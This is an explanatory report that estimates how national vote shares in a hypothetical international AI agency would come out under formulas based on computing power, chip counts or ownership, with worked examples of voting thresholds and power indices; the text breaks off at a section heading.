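# Estimated national vote shares in an AI agency under compute, chip-production and investment formulas

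## How weighted votes, thresholds and blocking minorities work

Under weighted voting, the members of an organisation hold different numbers of votes. Company shareholders vote this way, but the practice is less common among governments. Of 266 international organisations from the decades after the Second World War, around 45% decided by majority with one vote per member, 35% required unanimity and 20% weighted their votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Its overview is a rough literature review, and a lot of it comes from conversations with language models, so the details on any single body deserve some caution.

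Bodies that weight votes tend to deal in money or goods. They include the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and organisations that manage trade in a single commodity, where exports and imports are an obvious basis for the weights. Powerful states like weighted votes and sometimes stay out of bodies that lack them. The United States wanted weighted votes in the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, but did not get them in the 1994 agreement and refused to join. Weighted votes are riskier for weaker states because a few large members can override them.

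Some proposals for an international AI agency would give states votes in proportion to their AI capacity, measured by computing power, chip factories or investment. No such agency exists. The vote shares below are calculated from public estimates, and no government or institution has adopted them.

China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) gives each member an equal vote, regardless of capacity. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and by November it had 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Members seek consensus and, if they fail, decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members, according to the law professor Magliveras (2026). With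 29 members the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, a decision needs 14 votes. (Magliveras puts the figure at 13, but two-thirds of 20 is about 13.3.) Members pay different contributions, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, but those who pay more get no extra votes.

Most published designs for AI bodies also leave out vote weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China and has room for other states with leverage over AI development. The council is kept small because an agreement is easier to amend when fewer parties must consent. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies and cites the physics laboratory CERN,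 whose members make proportional contributions, as a reference point, but it does not specify how many votes each member would have. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA gives each member one vote and recognises capacity through its board, where 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology.

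### The Forethought proposal

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the most specific design for weighted voting. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. A coalition of governments would fund and oversee AGI's development, and members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Members would buy equity, or ownership shares, and receive votes according to how much they hold.

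Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. Forethought picks the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them. Taiwan would not be a founder, but it could join later.

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
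| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Not spelled out |
| Later members, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries yes, companies and individuals no |

Countries are in good standing if they neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. Half of their 10% is divided equally among them, and the other half in proportion to population.

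A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. They include the values that developers train into the AI, the release of a model and changes to the treaty. If all the equity carries votes, the nine founders together hold 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. The eight smaller founders could not block anything with their 15% of the votes, but six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, so any four can block one.

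That second condition appears in the summary of the proposal but not in the attached draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. The difference matters because part of the equity carries no votes. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% on offer and the agency counted only voting equity. The United States would then hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take even major decisions alone under the draft treaty. Its share reaches two-thirds once 22% of the equity is voteless. Forethought does not say whether voteless equity stays in the total, but a treaty would have to specify this.

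The 52% is a judgement about what the US government would accept, given American dominance in AI, rather than a measurement. In a footnote, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the best feasible option. Another footnote reports growing doubts about whether an international project is desirable at all. The paper also calls itself "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", so it is best read as a worked example.

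One model for an AI agency is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global satellite communications system. From 1964 it set votes by telephone traffic, and later by each member's use of the satellites. An AI agency that weighted votes by capacity would do something similar, measuring chips instead of telephone calls.

### From capacity to votes

Modern AI runs on specialised chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Developers use thousands of them at once to train a model, then more to answer users' requests. Compute means the computing power of these chips. Because chips differ in power, analysts often state totals in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, that would supply the same computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

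The countries that use AI chips are mostly not the ones that make them. Nvidia designs its processors, but other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. AI processors require leading-edge fabrication (the most advanced processes for making logic chips), which depends on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print a chip's finest features. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds EUV machines. Each processor is paired with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips in which South Korean firms are strong. Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three companies. A country that owns few AI chips can therefore still restrict other countries' supply.

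To turn any of this into votes, an agency has to make three choices in order.

A weighted-vote formula starts with a measure, such as H100-equivalents, factory output or dollars invested. It must also specify whether it counts all the capacity members have accumulated to date (a stock) or only what they added in one period, such as the past year (a flow). A flow favours countries that are building fast. Outsiders must be able to check the measure, or members will dispute every revision. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists two tools that would help: public information on compute as a guide to each actor's AI capabilities, and an international registry of AI chips.

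An attribution rule then assigns each unit of capacity to a country. Suppose an American company owns the chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips count for Malaysia if the rule goes by location, for the United States if it goes by the owner's nationality, and for China if it goes by user. The choice of rule changes how many votes each country gets but not the world total of capacity.

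The last step is division. Member *i*'s vote share is its capacity as a percentage of the capacity of all members:

v_i = 100 × c_i / Σc

Here c_i is member *i*'s capacity under the chosen measure and attribution rule, and Σc is the sum over all members. The units cancel, so the formula works for both chips and dollars.

For October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues give about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7 group of rich democracies. If an agency had just these three members, with the rest of the G7 voting as one, votes proportional to compute would give the United States 77.7%, China 16.6% and the others 5.7%. If China stayed out, the American share would rise to 93.2% with no change in American compute. The data are more than a year old and leave out most countries, so these shares only illustrate the arithmetic.

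Each member's vote share therefore depends on who else belongs and how fast the other members grow. If a member with 20% of the votes doubles its capacity while the others' capacity stays the same, its share rises to 33.3%, not 40%, because the total has grown too. A member that grows more slowly than the others loses vote share.

Existing organisations seldom allocate votes in strict proportion. The IMF's quota formula reduces the gaps between large and small economies, and the Fund also gives every member an equal number of basic votes. Intelsat eventually capped the United States' vote at 40%.

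### Passing and blocking

A threshold is the share of votes that a decision needs to pass, and a blocking minority is a group with enough votes to stop it. If a decision needs at least q% of all votes and its opponents hold b%, the remaining members can supply at most (100 − b)%. This is less than q%, so the decision fails, when b is greater than 100 − q. Opponents who hold exactly (100 − q)% cannot block the decision alone, because the other members still hold exactly q%.

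The rule "more than half" works slightly differently at the edge. A tie at 50–50 is not a majority, so opponents with 50% succeed.

| Threshold | To pass | To block | Where it applies today or has applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | More than 50% | 50% or more | World Bank, ordinary decisions |
| Two-thirds | At least 66.7% | More than 33.3% | Intelsat's board after 1973, substantive matters |
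| 75% | At least 75% | More than 25% | World Bank's main lending arm, increases in capital |
| 85% | At least 85% | More than 15% | IMF, amendments and quota changes |

These percentages are shares of all votes in the agency, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. WAICO's rule instead counts only members that vote.

A member whose share is large enough to block a decision by itself has a sole veto. The standard example is the IMF, where an 85% threshold lets the United States block an amendment without allies. No other country can do this, because none holds more than 15%. A member whose share meets the threshold by itself can decide alone. In the three-member example above, the United States, with 77.7%, can decide alone at a 75% threshold. At 85% it no longer can, and China, with 16.6%, gains a sole veto.

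Higher thresholds allow more members to hold a veto on their own. At two-thirds, at most two members can do so, because three shares above 33.3% would add up to more than 100%. The maximum rises to three members at 75% and six at 85%. The threshold has as much effect as the weights, and *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) treats it as a design choice for the IMF's Board of Governors.

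Intelsat's founders wrote a blocking rule into the agreements that governed it from 1964 to 1973. Forethought reports that 14 kinds of key decision required unanimity or, failing that, the American votes plus another 12.5%, which the United States could not get without some European votes. For budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of satellites, the additional share required fell to 8.5% after 60 days. The United States could find that much outside Europe, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

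### Vote share is not voting power

The effect of a vote depends on how it combines with the votes of others. Suppose four members have 40, 30, 26 and 4% of the votes, and a decision needs more than half. Any two of the larger three can pass a decision, but none of them can pass one with only the fourth member's support, since even 40 plus 4 is just 44. The fourth is therefore a powerless member, meaning that its 4% of the votes can never change an outcome.

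Voting theorists measure such effects with power indices. One of these, the Banzhaf index, is based on how often a member's vote is decisive. A coalition is any set of members who vote yes together, and a member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all members.

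Consider three members, A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes and a threshold of 51.

| Coalition | Votes | Result | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Loses | – |
| B | 49 | Loses | – |
| C | 1 | Loses | – |
| A and B | 99 | Wins | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | Wins | A, C |
| B and C | 50 | Loses | – |
| A, B and C | 100 | Wins | A |

The coalition of all three still wins if B leaves, with 51 votes, or if C leaves, with 99. It loses only if A leaves. Across all winning coalitions, A is critical three times and B and C once each, so their indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B, with 49 votes, has the same power as C, with one, because each can win only with A.

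If the threshold rises by one vote, to 52, A and C together fall short. Every winning coalition then contains both A and B, whose indices become 1/2 each, and C has no power. In *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, Kurz (2016) calculated exact indices for all 188 members of the IMF's Board of Governors, where earlier work had relied on approximations or smaller bodies, and found that Banzhaf shares there also react rather strongly to changes in the threshold.

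The fusion energy project ITER weights votes by contribution. The European Union has about 45.6% of the votes, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have about 9.1% each. Many ITER decisions require unanimity, but if more than half of the votes were enough, the EU could win with any one partner, while the other six could win without it only if they all agreed. The EU would be critical to 62 coalitions and each of the others to two, so the EU would have 84% of the voting power on the Banzhaf index and the others less than 3% each.

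The Shapley–Shubik index also measures voting power, but it gives equal weight to every order in which members could join a coalition, whereas the Banzhaf index gives equal weight to every coalition. In each order, the decisive member is the one whose arrival brings the total up to the threshold. A member's index is the share of orders in which it is decisive. A, B and C can arrive in six orders, and at a threshold of 51 A is decisive in four of them, B in one and C in one, so their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The ranking matches Banzhaf's, but A comes out somewhat stronger. The two indices can differ widely in larger bodies.

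Neither index accounts for politics, so both treat a coalition of the United States and China as just as likely as one of the United States and Japan. They also provide little information about bodies that rarely vote, such as the IMF's Executive Board, whose members seek consensus and bargain knowing how a vote would turn out. Both indices measure the power that the rules give members, without regard to their preferences, so they are better suited to comparing formulas than to predicting decisions.

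### The members, and the problem of the remainder

The calculations for each formula use the same fourteen members. Twelve are single countries or territories: the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom, India, Malaysia and Singapore. The thirteenth is the group of 26 other EU states. The fourteenth, the remainder, is everyone else.

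The list includes some members for the computing power they host, own or, like the Gulf states, plan to build. It includes Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan more for what they make. Taiwan is listed for its capacity, regardless of its chances of admission.

Voting as a bloc can greatly change the distribution of power, even though it leaves every vote share the same. Suppose A has 45% of the votes, B has 25%, the remainder has 30%, and decisions need more than half. The remainder could be one bloc, or it could be thirty countries with 1% each, voting separately.

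| Member | Vote share | Remainder as one bloc, either index | Remainder as thirty members, Banzhaf | Remainder as thirty members, Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 33.3% | 99.8% | 68.1% |
| B | 25% | 33.3% | 0.01% | 3.6% |
| Remainder, in total | 30% | 33.3% | 0.2% | 28.2% |

If the remainder votes as one bloc, it has as much voting power as A, because any two of the three voters make a majority. If it is split into thirty small countries, A needs only six of them to pass a decision that B opposes, while B needs twenty-six to pass one that A opposes.

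The Banzhaf figure of 99.8% comes from counting all coalitions equally, which amounts to assuming that each small country votes by coin toss. Around fifteen of the thirty then vote each way, and A almost always finds the six it needs. Shapley–Shubik gives far more weight to coalitions that very few or nearly all of the thirty have joined, where B and the small countries are decisive more often. Neither figure is likely to be reliable for a real agency, where small countries neither vote at random nor all vote together.

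## Votes by computing power located in each country

The most literal compute formula counts the AI chips located in each member country, regardless of who owns or rents them. This has a practical advantage over counting by owner or user, because a government can inspect, tax or switch off chips on its own territory.

The best public data on where computing power is located come from the AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, introduced in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. If every country joined the agency, these percentages would also be their vote shares, and the other twelve members would together hold the remaining 18%. If China stayed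 out, the United States would hold 72 of the remaining 90 points, or 80%.

### From customs records to national shares

No government keeps a census of the world's AI chips, so Epoch works from trade and production data. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a finished processor to its memory, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report on the explorer. Trade data suit the task because most chips therefore cross at least one border before they are used, and customs officers record the crossing.

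In outline, a member's capacity is what it imports, minus what it sends on, plus what it makes and keeps:

c_i = M_i − X_i + D_i

Here M_i is member *i*'s imports of AI chips, X_i is its re-exports, and D_i is its domestic production that is not exported, all in units of computing power. For most members D_i is close to zero. For China it includes Huawei's Ascend chips, but Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Taiwan's capacity is hard to estimate because the chips are made there, so its capacity is production minus exports, a small difference between two very large numbers.

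Customs records have no separate category for AI chips. Officials classify goods by numerical code, and most countries publish only the first six digits. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the six-digit code for processors mixes AI chips with ordinary ones, and a total that includes the code for laptops may overstate AI trade. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processors, which include Nvidia's AI chips. But imports under that code fall far short of what TSMC makes for Nvidia, probably because many processors arrive inside servers or on graphics cards and are recorded under other codes.

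The choice of trade code can affect vote shares more than anything else. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses one code for processor and controller chips and another for servers. World imports in 2023 were $304 billion under the first and $35 billion under the second. An agency that relied on the first code would allocate votes for many chips unrelated to AI.

Customs records also give values in dollars, which must be converted to H100-equivalents to calculate votes by compute. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about $31,000 per H100, this sum would buy 4.6 million H100-equivalents. If newer chips supply the same computing power at half the price, it would buy 9.2 million.

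Countries pay different prices for computing power, so an error of this kind does not cancel out of the vote shares. Between 2024 and April 2025 China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia developed to comply with US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power of those chips at about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That works out at $82,000 per H100-equivalent, or 2.6 times the price of an H100. Votes based on the dollar value of imports would therefore give China a larger share than the computing power of these chips justifies.

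Re-exports are the hardest term to get right. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the agency used Malaysia's records, Malaysia would keep votes for about $3.2 billion of servers that had left the country, whereas using China's records would give those votes to China. If the agency used each country's own figures, it would count the servers twice.

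Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so they amount to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents. The treaty would need to specify whether Hong Kong counts as part of China and whether chips in storage count as capacity.

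### Why the older counts differ

Before the explorer, many comparisons relied on Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together. As of May 2025, Epoch placed about three-quarters of the world's GPU-cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China, with only marginal shares in Germany, Japan and France. Under these figures, China would have 15% of the votes, compared with 10% using customs data.

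The cluster dataset lists individual machines. Researchers use public documents to record each machine's location, owner, chips and power supply, along with how certain they are that it exists. When a company has announced only the power supply, they estimate the number of chips from it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, states that the 75% and 15% are shares of the performance in its own dataset. They are shares of world capacity only if the dataset misses the same proportion of machines in every country.

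The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese part of the data as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems, and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. On that reasoning, China's true share should be above 15%, but the estimate from customs data is 10%.

A rough calculation suggests that cluster counts overstate China's share because they miss much of the computing power in China but an even larger proportion in the United States. The October 2025 totals from Abecassis and colleagues are 1.08 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 231,000 for China, nearly the same ratio as the cluster shares. Epoch's smuggling report equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025, so the world had about 22 million. If the United States had around 70% to 75% of that, it had about 16 million, and the October total is 7% of its stock.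 For China, the newsletter *Weekly* gives an Epoch estimate that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The October total is 20% of that, or 13% if the median estimate of smuggled chips is included.

The dates differ as well. The cluster shares are from May 2025, and the world's compute has more than doubled since.

Epoch also tracks the largest data centres individually. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), by July 2026 this tracker covered more than 60 sites, running or under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of the sites were in China. The tracker is useful for following the biggest projects, but an agency could not use it to allocate votes, because it leaves out nearly three-quarters of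 the compute and a country with fifty medium-sized data centres would get nothing. Allocating votes by the number of sites would be even worse, because sites vary so much in capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

The tracker does let us estimate the world total. If 12 million H100-equivalents are 27% of it, the world had about 44 million in mid-2026. This is twice the 22 million of seven months earlier, which fits the pace reported in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The calculations below use both totals, each accurate at best to within perhaps 15 or 20%.

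### Chips, computing power and watts

China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch's summary of the explorer, and about 18% of the world's AI chips, according to 何. The 18% figure deserves less confidence because 何's account wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington. 何 attributes the gap to export controls and China's reliance on lower-performance chip models. Together, the two shares imply that the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

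Counting chips would therefore almost double China's votes. The United States would presumably lose some. Its share would fall from 72% to about 66% if chips outside China were equally powerful on average in every country, but they may not be.

A chip count is easy to verify because an inspector can tally serial numbers without knowing what each chip can do. But if votes depended on it, members would benefit from keeping old hardware plugged in, and a government could gain influence by buying the cheapest processors that met the treaty's definition of an AI chip. The number of chips and their total computing power are also diverging. In the third quarter of 2026, the American chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI processors known as TPUs than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

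H100-equivalents avoid this problem but introduce a smaller one, because computing power can be measured in more than one way. *Diversion and resale* counts 8-bit operations per second, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts 16-bit operations, which are slower but more precise. Chips differ in how much they speed up at lower precision, so the conversion favours some chip models over others. Memory and the links between chips also matter, particularly for running AI agents. Epoch's new index of capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An agency that switched from 8-bit compute to this index would shift votes towards whoever had bought the newest chips.

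Compute could also be measured by the electric power it uses. Measured in gigawatts, China's share of AI compute is around 11% in Epoch's ownership data, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch attributes to Chinese companies are only about 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. The dates of the two figures may not match exactly, but a higher share by power is what one would expect if Chinese chips do less computing per watt. Measuring power would appeal to inspectors because it is hard to hide, but allocating votes this way would favour countries with inefficient hardware.

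### Stock and flow

The 72% is cumulative, covering all computing power acquired since 2022. For the first half of 2026 alone, 何 reports an American share of 78%. Epoch's summary does not include this figure either, so it needs the same caution as the chip count.

The gap between the two is only six points because the stock is so new. Emberson finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of today's stock was added in the past twelve months. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If that continues, the stock's growth will slow towards the same rate, and the most recent year's chips will make up about 60% of the stock.

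The effect of a flow on a stock share is a weighted average. If the stock grows by a factor g, and a member with share s takes a share f of what is added, its new share is

s′ = (s + (g − 1) × f) / g

If the world's compute doubles and the United States takes 78% of the addition, its share of the stock rises from 72% to (72 + 78)/2, or 75%. If it also took 78% of the additions in the first half of 2026, and the stock grew by between 60% and 100% to end at 72% American, then the American share at the start of the year was 66 to 68%. An earlier Epoch estimate gave the United States about 75% of frontier AI capacity at the end of 2025. That estimate cannot belong to the same series, and combining the two would show an American decline that did not happen.

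The flow of new computing power also varies much more than the stock. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, China's share of the stock would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. In a half-year like the first half of 2026, when the world added about 22 million H100-equivalents, the same decision would raise China's share of the flow by nearly 3 points. Under a flow formula, American export licences and Chinese import permits would both shift votes within months, and each government would know this when deciding.

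A stock formula needs a rule for old chips. Adding up imports since 2022 counts every chip bought since then as still running, although owners have retired or scrapped some of them. At present growth rates, counting these chips hardly affects the shares, and neither do gaps in the early years of the sales data. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. If growth slowed, retirement would start to matter, and members with older chips would lose votes.

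### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have brought some in. Epoch estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China.

*Diversion and resale* estimates the number from both ends of the trade. The first estimate starts with chips that went missing outside China. American indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts these allegations because courts have not tested most of them and some of the chips may never have arrived.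 It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, with a central assumption that a quarter has been detected and a range of 10% to 80%. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling such chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers that reporters have found by the volume each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median is 700,000, with an even wider range. Epoch combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the first, which is based on cases with specific quantities.

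The two estimates agree, which is somewhat reassuring, though they rely on some of the same reporting. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which is close to a guess. Epoch bases it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

It is unclear whether the explorer's 10% already includes these chips. Epoch's summary says that the figure includes China's own production but does not mention smuggling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that its separate estimates of who owns the world's chips exclude smuggled ones. The Malaysian discrepancy shows that customs data can capture part of the trade, since Chinese officers logged servers that Malaysian officers had not. At $31,000 per H100, though, the missing $3.2 billion equals only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, well short of the median.

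The table gives China's vote share calculated in two ways, both using the world total of 22 million for the end of 2025. One column assumes that the explorer's 10% excludes all smuggled chips, and adds them. The other starts instead from the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies held legally.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Added to the explorer's 10% | Added to legal holdings of 1.16 million |
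|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 290,000 (low) | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| 660,000 (median) | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 17.3% | 12.5% |

Legal holdings account for only about half of the explorer's 10%. Different dates and definitions may explain some of the gap, but it would be easier to explain if the explorer's figure already included a good part of the smuggled chips. In that case the left-hand column counts them twice, and China's share is nearer 10% than 13%. A range of 8 to 13% seems fair. The world total had doubled by mid-2026, so the same smuggled chips would now add half as many percentage points to China's share, though smuggling has presumably continued.

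Smuggling does not change the world total, because the chips were made in legitimate factories and already appear in some country's customs records. Any votes that China gained would come from the countries that the records wrongly credit, which in many of the known cases are places like Malaysia and Singapore rather than the United States. For example, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could find the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China, but the case shows that an agency could not rely on import records and would have to send people to count the chips.

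The smuggled chips are also more powerful than the ones China gets legally. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips with the computing power of 480,000 H100s, because about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Leaving them out therefore lowers China's vote share more under a compute formula than under a chip count.

### The Gulf, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands

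Together, the twelve members other than the United States and China have 18% of the stock, or about 8 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, but each country's share of that is much less certain.

A country needs about 440,000 H100-equivalents, one per cent of the mid-2026 stock, for each percentage point of the vote. The many sites in Epoch's cluster data built around recent Nvidia chips have 0.8 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of power, so each point requires between a third and a half of a gigawatt of up-to-date AI data centres. A single 100-megawatt site, large by the standards of a few years ago, would give a country 0.2 or 0.3% of the vote.

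Published rankings can greatly overstate the computing power located in the Gulf states. Voronoi (2025) puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia third with over 7 million, behind 39.6 million for the United States. On those figures the UAE would have more than a quarter of the votes. But the ranking seems to have counted sites that were still under construction, and some where construction had not started, as working computers. Epoch's cluster data list almost exactly these amounts as plans. A five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030, is listed at 20 million, and a one-gigawatt part of the same campus is listed separately at 2.5 million, so adding the two entries counts that part twice. Three planned Saudi projects add up to 7.1 million.

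The same ranking gives the UAE about 188,000 physical chips. If all of them were running, and each had 2.5 times the power of an H100, as Nvidia's recent models do, the country would have 470,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1% of the world's compute in mid-2026. This is a rough upper limit, because the 188,000 may include chips for unfinished sites and would exclude any that arrived later. Saudi Arabia's share is probably lower. The first phase of its main project, by the state-backed company Humain, is planned to have 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which would give the country 0.1% of the votes.

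Japan's share can be estimated indirectly. Abecassis and colleagues give a combined 79,000 H100-equivalents for Japan, Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Canada. Their count seems to have covered 7% of American compute and up to 20% of Chinese compute. If it also covered between 7 and 20% of the compute in these six countries, they had between 400,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 2 to 5% of the world total. Japan used to be among the leaders in supercomputing, but its own share must be smaller than the combined figure, and an equal split would give it less than 1%.

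The shares of South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands are even harder to estimate. The largest Korean entry in Epoch's cluster data is a proposed three-gigawatt site, which earns no votes because the formula counts only chips already in place. The only firm upper limit on each country's share is the 18% that the three split with nine other members, and none is likely to come near it. Each would need about as much computing power as a large American data-center campus to reach even 2 or 3%. A formula based on location also gives them no credit for their part in making AI chips.

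If the six G7 countries have 2 to 5% and the two Gulf states around 1%, then 12 to 15% of the world's compute is in other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and most of the EU. Errors are likely to be concentrated in this group because it includes the hubs where chips are traded. Some of the votes credited to these countries may be based on chips that are now in China.

A blank cell in the table means there is no separate estimate. The entries for Japan and the UAE are the rough upper limits calculated above. By flow, the United States has 78%, and China and the other twelve members share the remaining 22%. By chip count, all members except China share 82%.

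| Member | Stock, acquired since 2022 | Flow, first half of 2026 | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 78% | |
| China | 10% (8–13%, depending on smuggled chips) | | 18% |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to about 1% | | |
| Saudi Arabia | | | |
| Japan | Less than 5% | | |
| South Korea | | | |
| Taiwan | | | |
| Netherlands | | | |
| United Kingdom, India, Malaysia, Singapore, other EU states and the remainder | | | |
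| All twelve members other than the United States and China | 18% | | |

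## Votes by who owns or uses the computing power

Counting chips by location gives a host country votes for chips it may neither own nor use. The other two attribution rules count chips by owner or by user. All three produce the same result wherever a country's own companies own and use the chips located there. They differ most for countries that host foreign data centres.

Governments already make competing claims of this kind. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under international law, a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. A country may also make a claim when a data centre stores the data of users from that country. None of these claims guarantees control, which also depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

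### The Malaysian data centre

Suppose an agency's members have one million AI chips of equal power. An American company owns 100,000 of them in a data centre in Malaysia and rents them all to a Chinese developer. The other 900,000 are not in dispute: 600,000 count for the United States, 100,000 for China, 20,000 for Malaysia and 180,000 for the other members.

| Member | By location | By owner | By user |
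|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| China | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Malaysia | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Other members | 18% | 18% | 18% |

The data centre adds ten percentage points to the vote share of whichever country is credited with it. If votes are assigned by owner, the United States can pass decisions alone at a two-thirds threshold, which it cannot do if they are assigned by location or user. If votes are assigned by user, China gains the power to block decisions alone at an 85% threshold. Malaysia has six times as many votes by location as by owner or user.

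Giving all three countries full credit would raise the total to 1.2 million chips, and the other members' share would fall from 18% to 15% because of a contract that doesn't involve them. The treaty therefore has to include a single rule for who gets the credit, or divide the credit for each chip between the claimants.

The example exaggerates the stakes of a single contract. In mid-2026, 100,000 H100-equivalents were only about 0.2% of the world's AI compute.

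### Who owns the chips

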